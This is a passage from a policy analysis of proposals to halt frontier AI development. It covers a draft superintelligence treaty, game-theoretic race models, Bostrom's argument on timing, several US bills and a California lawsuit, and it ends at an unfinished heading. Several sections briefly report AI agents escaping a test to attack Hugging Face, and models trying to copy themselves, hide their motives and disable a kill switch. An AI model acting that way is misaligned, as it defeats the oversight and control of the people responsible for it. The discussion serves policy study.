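A trial of reform is fair only if the reform could plausibly prevent the harm. For frontier AI, the rules would have to cover internal testing as well as released products, because the July models did their damage before one of them was on sale. Reform would also require inspectors whom the company doesn't choose and can't limit to an 18-day window, and someone with the power to stop a project when an inspector finds a serious fault.

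The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, and so far they haven't. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs is dangerous, and it is also a poor test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 3% a year under weak rules and 1% a year under strong ones. The chance of three years without one is then about 91% under the weak rules and 97% under the strong ones. Three such years would therefore provide almost no evidence about which rules were in force, let alone whether they were good enough.

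Near misses are more useful because they happen more often and people survive them. A trial could count as a failure if audited companies kept losing control of their agents, discovered serious incidents late or hid them, or ignored an auditor's findings without consequences. For this to work, the law would have to require companies to report events in which nobody was hurt, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. It would also have to allow for the number of reported incidents rising at first because of better reporting, even while safety improves.

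California's timetable gives some idea of how long all this takes:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, with its compulsory audits |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs the two laws on auditors |
| From January 2027 | The state publishes yearly summaries of incident reports under SB 53 and reviews which models the law should cover |
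| January 2029 | Auditors must register, although some deadlines in the two laws will come about a year earlier |

The first official summary under a simple disclosure law comes fifteen months after the law is signed. A law on compulsory testing would also need trained auditors and agreed methods, so if a legislature passed one in 2027, two years of results would probably not be available until 2029 or 2030. This is a rough estimate, and a determined government could move faster by starting with the auditors that companies hire under the White House accord. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for transformative AI, assumes that building the necessary institutions will take years and concludes that governments must start before the dangerous capabilities appear.

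If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of a three-year trial would use about 125 times as much as the largest at the start. Rules that worked well on the first models might be useless for the last ones, and inspectors might find this out only after the rules had failed. A trial would be more informative if capabilities grew more slowly while it ran, which is part of the appeal of the pacing that Amodei began to call for later in 2026.

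## The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would end only once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō.

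The signatories are unusually varied. O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, names four of them in its headline. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* adds the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, who served under Presidents Obama and Biden, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates. Such different people probably didn't all sign for the same reason. The organizers list worries from economic obsolescence to extinction, and people who fear one may want a different ban from people who fear the other.

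Both conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, as the mirror-life scientists did for mirror bacteria. But nobody defined what would count as a consensus or who would measure it, and AI researchers disagree so widely that they may never reach one. The one-sentence statement also leaves open who would enforce the ban. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, offered an answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

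### What the treaty would require

The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. They could add other members later. A technical body under the council would run inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

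The limits on training depend on how many operations a run uses:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty bans training, although the technical body may exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
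- For models that already exist, the treaty bans further training above 10²³.

These limits are far below the amount of compute developers now use. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the upper limit, and California's SB 53 only starts to apply at 100 times that limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, but developers would have to go back to smaller training runs and could not build better models by the usual methods.

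Within 120 days, every member would have to find all its larger groups of AI chips and put them under monitoring. The cutoff is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centers could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

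The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part. Members would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach whatever the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They cite Asilomar as a precedent for scientists giving up research, but that halt was short and narrow.

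Members would rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad. They could also request a surprise inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. However, the draft requires the whole council to agree to each inspection, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself. This is a serious flaw in a treaty between two governments that distrust each other, because each would have to fall back on its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

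Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft authorizes the same measures against members that cheat. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a nuclear power could start a war that the treaty's supporters would also want to prevent.

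The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of chips, and it would remain a possible target afterward. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. They suggest ending it once researchers have a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work, and once there is a single, globally monitored project to proceed with.

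### Why less might not be enough

Scher and colleagues accept that bans are usually a bad way to deal with a dangerous technology. Their argument for an exception has three main steps:

1. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before developers train it. Governments therefore have to limit something they can measure, such as compute, and leave a wide margin.
2. The halt has to come before a dangerous model exists. Once it does, governments must control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. A model that can do AI research could also find better methods, which would offset the limits on hardware.
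3. A limit on compute alone would soon stop working, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Governments therefore have to restrict research too.

At that rate, in less than six years developers could train a model as capable as Grok 4 without exceeding the treaty's upper limit. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. The rate would presumably fall if nobody could experiment on large models, but a ban on large training runs would still become less effective each year that research continued.

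The argument depends most on its first step. If tests gave reliable warning before a dangerous training run, governments could use a conditional pause and let development continue until a warning came. There is good evidence that today's tests are not that reliable. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would break into Hugging Face. But Scher and colleagues also make a prediction when they treat models trained with 2025 methods and fewer than 10²⁴ operations as safe. Developers have since trained and released models far above that level without a catastrophe. Unpredictability is a reason for some margin, but it doesn't show that the limit should be hundreds of times below the frontier instead of close to it. The main reason for such a low limit is the third step, because a low limit takes longer to become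 useless.

The second step may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of August 2025 would not clearly speed up the path to superintelligence. If running the models of late 2026 can, a treaty signed now would also have to control how people use them. The draft mostly avoids such controls because they would require much more invasive monitoring.

All three steps rest on the belief that superintelligence built with present methods could easily escape human control, and that people could not recover if it did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend this belief. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want governments to rely on personal judgments like these. Scher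 and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That is true, but nuclear engineers can calculate many of those risks from the known ways a reactor can fail.

The case for the treaty rests on a forecast, so it fails the strict version of the insufficiency test and has to meet the forecast version. The case is fairly strong against audits and disclosure, which leave developers free to build superintelligence as long as they document it. It is weaker against a binding conditional halt or a cap near the present frontier, because either could take effect before a disaster and would give up much less than the treaty.

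### Whether anyone could check compliance

The treaty's cutoff is 16 H100 chips, and compliance gets harder to check as a hidden project gets smaller. A data center with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

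Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the treaty's upper limit, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass it in about twelve days. That cluster would need about sixteen years to match the training run for Grok 4. Inspectors could therefore miss many small violations and still prevent the largest training runs, as long as training methods did not improve much.

The ban on improving methods is the hardest part to check. A project with hundreds of researchers and thousands of chips would probably attract notice, but Scher and colleagues concede that work on a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. A government that wanted to cheat could put such a project in a military facility, where foreign inspectors would have little reason to look.

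Checking what a known chip is doing is easier, though still awkward. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also measure power use, or rerun some of the work to check that the owner described it honestly. A better solution would be a lock inside the chip that limits its use even when no inspector is present. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that locks able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate.

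In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system, a "Compute Pause Button", which combines chip locks with a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and limits on production. Although one of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, they acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, especially changes to hardware, are not ready to use, and that better methods would soon make any fixed compute limit obsolete. They suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the limit useful for longer, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters.

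Governments may become willing to sign only after verification has become harder. According to the interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher expects the United States and China to take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing systems, so he thinks an agreement against superintelligence is more plausible than people assume. Scher and colleagues fear that by then there will be secret state facilities, more chips to find, and models that can help build their successors. Both could be right, which is a reason to start tracking chips and developing locks before anyone agrees to a halt. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese presidents and a promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

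The United States and China have done little like this. In 2024 they agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither was worried enough about superintelligence to stop. In the fall of 2026, the White House chose voluntary commitments. The administration lets American companies pick their own auditors, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into those companies' data centers. China's government would presumably be just as reluctant to admit Americans.

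### The race between states

The most common objection to any halt is that China would carry on. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had recently announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

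The objection is largely right about a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is why they propose a treaty. But under a treaty, each country may do better by cheating while the other keeps its word.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when that is true. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the October statement. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to get superintelligence first, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that the system escapes control and ruins both countries. A safe win is worth 1 and the catastrophe is worth −C, so at C = 3 the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

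The table applies their formula to two equally capable states in a contest where losing safely is worth nothing. The numbers are the expected payoffs to the first state.

| First state | Second state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

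At C = 1, each state does better to race whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people have in mind when they say a halt is impossible. At C = 3, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether the two trust each other to pause. At C = 10, each does better to pause whatever the other does. The first pattern gives way to the second at about C = 1.6, and the second to the third at about C = 8.9.

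Verification would help most in the middle case, because each government would keep its promise if it could be sure the other would too. In the first case, inspections would also have to lead to penalties large enough to remove the reward for cheating.

The result depends on several other assumptions. States have less reason to race if luck plays a larger part in who wins, or if winning brings less of an advantage. If one state is well ahead, the two may choose differently. For example, if the leader would have an 88% chance of winning when both pause, then at C = 3 it pauses even if its rival races, and the rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is almost exactly what Americans fear about China. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

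The model also favors a moratorium by assuming that if both states pause, one of them will still end up with superintelligence, and that it is certain to be safe. A pause in the model therefore loses nothing through delay. The treaty guarantees neither superintelligence nor its safety. A real moratorium would look less favorable if a long halt caused large losses or if nobody learned how to build superintelligence safely in the meantime.

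Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful, which would raise C. They cite the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not that the leaders of the United States or China consider a loss of control several times worse than losing the race, which the model requires for two equal rivals. Some of the evidence has also weakened, since the 2023 American executive order they cite is no longer in force.

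### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, has made the fullest recent case against a long wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

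In his simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it now would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is slightly more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

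The 97% is a statement about averages, and few people would accept that gamble. Bostrom himself notes that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore moves on to a more useful question, which is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

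| How fast the risk falls | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years |
| By 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| By 1% a year, with later years of life counting for less | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29 years |
| The same, but life afterward is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |

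When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is usually better, because people die during the wait and gain little safety from it. But the wait in the last column goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as Bostrom varies how much people value the future, so such figures can't determine how long a treaty should last.

The model also overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which he represents as 2.5% of them dying each year. The actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is less than 1% of the world's population a year, because most people who die are old. If the death rate in his formula is 1%, the best wait in the 20% case with fast progress rises from eight months to between eight and nine years. That is still shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, but long enough to justify a serious pause on Bostrom's own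 terms.

Whether a halt is justified also depends on what medicine could achieve during it. The treaty would allow AI for diagnosis and drug discovery, as well as continued use of existing general models. The medical benefit lost to delay is therefore what superintelligence would add beyond that progress, which nobody can estimate well. Bostrom accepts that if some other breakthrough slowed aging, a much longer wait could be worthwhile. There would also be economic losses, which Scher and colleagues expect to fall on industry and financial markets. Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another as they compete for limited resources.

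The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's position in *Full speed ahead*, calling it a form of accelerationism that he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he might be saved by faster medical progress, but he worries more that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" and expected people to quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Someone replied in its defense that it was one part of a larger moral view.

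The largest omission from Bostrom's 2026 paper is future generations. Anyone who gives weight to the people who would live after us has a much stronger reason to wait, since extinction would prevent all of their lives and a delay would not. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. He left this perspective out deliberately and says that the 2026 results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

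He suggests nearly the reverse of the treaty. Developers would move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He argues that researchers would learn most during this pause because they could study the real system. He fears that an international ban would become permanent or require a system of control that grew totalitarian. He is more open to an agreement in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a limited time and inspectors confirm that they have done so.

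The plan works only if developers can study such a system without losing control of it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can. The attack on Hugging Face lends some support to this doubt, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test even though they were far from superintelligent.

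## The American bill and lawsuit to stop frontier development

The treaty to prevent superintelligence would need the consent of at least two rival governments, but a single act of Congress or court order could stop frontier development within the United States. In the fall of 2026, people sought both an act of Congress and a court order to do so.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the bill on September 23. Its supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

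### A ban, a pause and a new department

Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the main terms. The bill would:

- permanently ban superintelligence;
- pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules;
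- require developers to submit their plans to the department before they build a model, and to get its approval before they release one;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and let the government take away a company's federal charter and destroy its technology.

Like the pause David Manheim wanted in 2023, the bill's pause would give companies a reason to want the regulator open quickly. But the pause would last until the regulator was staffed, and a senator who disliked AI could prolong it by blocking appointments.

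Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote. The bill's provision for approval before release is much milder than the ban and close to what Dario Amodei proposed in June, so someone could support that part and reject the rest.

In March, Sanders had introduced a bill that would slow AI development less directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to require federal review of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and stop new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the climate. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country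 would qualify for exports, since those laws would have to include union jobs at data centers and a local right to refuse the centers.

The data center bill is poorly designed as a safety measure. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers and rent more computing power from others. Even if Congress wrote excellent safety rules, the moratorium would continue until Congress had also dealt with wages and power bills.

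### Whether the definition is too broad

Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September, defined it to include any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This would have covered AI merely as capable as a person, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence. By September 23 the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

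The complaint that the sponsors would ban human-level AI fairly describes their summary but not their later wording. However, the later wording doesn't settle which humans AI should be compared with. Current models already outperform the average adult, but not the best specialists, at many written tasks. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by specifying all humans.

A more troublesome part of the bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and hacking into computers by circumventing restrictions. In their September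 release, the sponsors wrote that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies use today.

Casar has said that nobody is coming to take away people's ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the list of traits unless companies can remove the traits from their existing models. The sponsors may intend this, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But a model that can write a convincing liar into a short story has some capacity to deceive, and nobody knows how to reliably remove that capacity while keeping the ability to write such characters.

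The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which could discourage safety testing. A company can often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. If possessing a model with a banned trait is a crime, its staff have a reason not to test thoroughly. Prosecutors could counter this by treating a failure to test as reckless. It would be simpler to require developers to report the trait and give them a fixed time to remove it or shut the model down.

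*Reason* also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, whether or not they have done any harm. This objection is weaker, because the halt on mirror bacteria is also based on what they could do, and that halt is justified. *Reason* would have to show that the forecast of harm from the banned systems is poor.

### Two milder bills

Members of both parties introduced two milder bills in the House on July 23, the same week OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits with a limited power to stop development.

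The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million must publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire a government-licensed organization that continually assesses their safeguards and can see unredacted records at any time.

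If that organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only if there is a new finding. In a hearing, the secretary has the burden of justifying the order. The FRONTIER Act therefore includes a conditional halt, but only for one developer's model at a time.

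The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In a hypothetical case, an assessor that expected a model to bring $500 billion in benefits could approve it despite a 1% chance of a $40 trillion loss, because the expected loss is only $400 billion. The assessor would also risk little by being wrong, since people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

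In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, Daniel King praises the bill for leaving technical standards to licensed assessors, who can update them as models change. It would also close the gap that California's SB 53 left in July, because developers would have to report any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would see many incidents but could act only on large ones. The bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as SB 53's. The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, so states could do little if federal enforcement were weak.

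The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed could owe $20 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a company could argue that the bill doesn't cover such an attack. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Still, it is odd that lawmakers who cited the attack left room for the company's argument.

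A working switch may also be hard to build. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch.

### What only the ban would prevent

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the July attack, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover, and the use of AI to create new viruses. The table compares how the three bills would deal with those harms and two others that have not fully happened yet.

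| Harm | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and attack another company | Bans models able to do this | Requires a report; allows a halt only if a catastrophe is imminent | Allows a shutdown order afterward, unless the testing exception applies |
| AI helps somebody make a biological weapon | Bans models able to help | Requires outside assessment; allows a halt if a catastrophe is imminent | Requires companies to be able to cut off dangerous users |
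| AI takes over AI research | Bans models able to automate or greatly accelerate it | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| A company builds superintelligence | Bans it permanently | Allows it unless a catastrophe is imminent | Allows it if the company can shut it down |

The harms that have already happened, or nearly happened, are in the first two rows, where the milder bills would help. The ban differs most from those bills in the last two rows. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could approach superintelligence in many steps, each of which looked acceptable to an assessor. An official would have to recognize the dangerous step while it was still imminent and be willing to stop it. Sanders and Casar's ban would stop everyone in the country earlier, without waiting for an official to notice the danger.

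They justify this mainly with the companies' record. Sanders says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have taken no meaningful steps to keep their promises to pause. Casar told reporters that letting firms set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Both points count against voluntary commitments, but the two milder bills are binding, and Congress has not tried either. The ban therefore fails the strict version of the insufficiency test.

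The argument is stronger as a forecast. The FRONTIER Act depends on a secretary of commerce who serves a president opposed to restricting AI, and waiting until a danger is "imminent" may be too late if models improve quickly. But the president would also choose the head of a Department of Artificial Intelligence, so a more drastic law would still depend on the president. The sponsors have also offered little evidence that a stronger FRONTIER Act, such as one with a lower threshold for stopping a model, would fail.

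Some people who share the sponsors' fears thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because they worried about China. Sanders responds by citing Ronald Reagan's arms talks with the Soviet Union. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but it would not delay the American pause until one was agreed.

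### After the midterms

None of the four bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September, although ten House members from both parties had urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Any bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

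Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which somewhat improves the ban's chances. Sanders and Casar had wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats took Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Casar now seems to be seeking a narrower law. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republicans. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, mostly because of the use of AI in research.

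This narrower ban is easier to justify than the full one. It targets the process most likely to leave regulators too little time, which neither milder bill specifically limits. Even Arvind Narayanan, a critic of drastic measures, is open to regulating that process. In Burke's terms, Casar would remove the diseased part and leave the rest of the industry alone.

Such a rule would be hard to word, though. Sanders and Casar never defined recursive self-improvement in their first bill, and developers already use AI for much of their programming. A ban on using AI to greatly accelerate research would stop ordinary work at every leading company. Companies could easily avoid a narrower ban on research with no human involvement by having someone approve each step without reading it. A workable rule would probably have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, and let inspectors check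 that they have enough time to make them.

### The lawsuit against five companies

On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking the halt that Congress had not ordered. The groups were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The alliance's leader had called for a more measured approach seven weeks earlier.

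California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The groups argue that continuing to build systems that the companies admit they cannot reliably control is unfair and creates a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or comfort. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they cite past incidents and future harm. They also rely on executives' statements. In 2025, for example, Amodei put the chance of a disastrous outcome from AI at 25%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

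The groups want a court order barring each company from developing models more capable than its current best. People could keep using today's models. But the court would need a way to compare models' capabilities, and the limit would differ from company to company. Meta could not build a model as good as one that Anthropic already sells. If Anthropic's model is safe enough to stay on the market, it is hard to explain why Meta's equivalent would be too dangerous to build. The British government's position in the *Belmarsh* litigation had the same kind of inconsistency.

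### What a California court would require

The groups must first show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a practice that threatened its mission, not counting time spent on the lawsuit. Groups already working on AI safety or child protection can probably meet the requirement if they kept good records.

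They must then show that the practice is wrongful. California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases, but under one common test, the judge weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. The companies would bring evidence of its usefulness in medicine, science and the economy.

The executives' statements would help the groups show that the companies knew of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. But lead paint had already been poisoning children for decades. A court can also act against harm that has not happened yet, if the harm is likely and not merely possible. A 25% chance of disaster is enormous by any ordinary safety standard, but Amodei was giving a personal estimate about AI development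 in general. The court would need evidence about what the next models from these five companies would do.

If the groups want a halt before trial, the judge will consider how likely they are to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A very strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, which helps plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body will probably win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, courts should presume that delay would harm the public more than an injunction would harm the defendant. Private groups don't get this presumption, but California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits filed their case, may be able to use it.

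The requirement that an order fit the harm is the one most likely to defeat a complete halt. California judges generally try to stop the harmful part of a lawful business and let the rest continue. In *ConAgra*, the court upheld the paint companies' liability but narrowed the cleanup they had to pay for to homes built before 1951, because the evidence did not connect their promotions to later homes.

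The best-documented harm from frontier AI is that agents have escaped from tests and entered other people's systems. A court could address that without freezing capabilities, by ordering stricter isolation, outside monitoring and prompt reporting. To justify a freeze, the groups would have to prove that more capable models would probably cause serious harm even with those measures in place, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

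A judge might also decline to intervene. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to regulate a complicated industry because they consider legislatures and agencies better equipped to do it. The companies can point out that Congress is considering several bills on this subject. The groups can answer that the companies are still developing frontier AI in the meantime.

The requirement of fit works much like the necessity step in proportionality review, so the nonprofits face a form of the insufficiency test whether or not they accept it. One advantage a court has over a legislature here is that it can start with a limited order, require regular reports, and tighten the order within months if the companies ignore it or it doesn't work. For people who fear that a trial of reform would take too long, such an order may be the most useful result of a lawsuit, even if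 the judge refuses the halt the nonprofits asked for.

### Florida's narrower request

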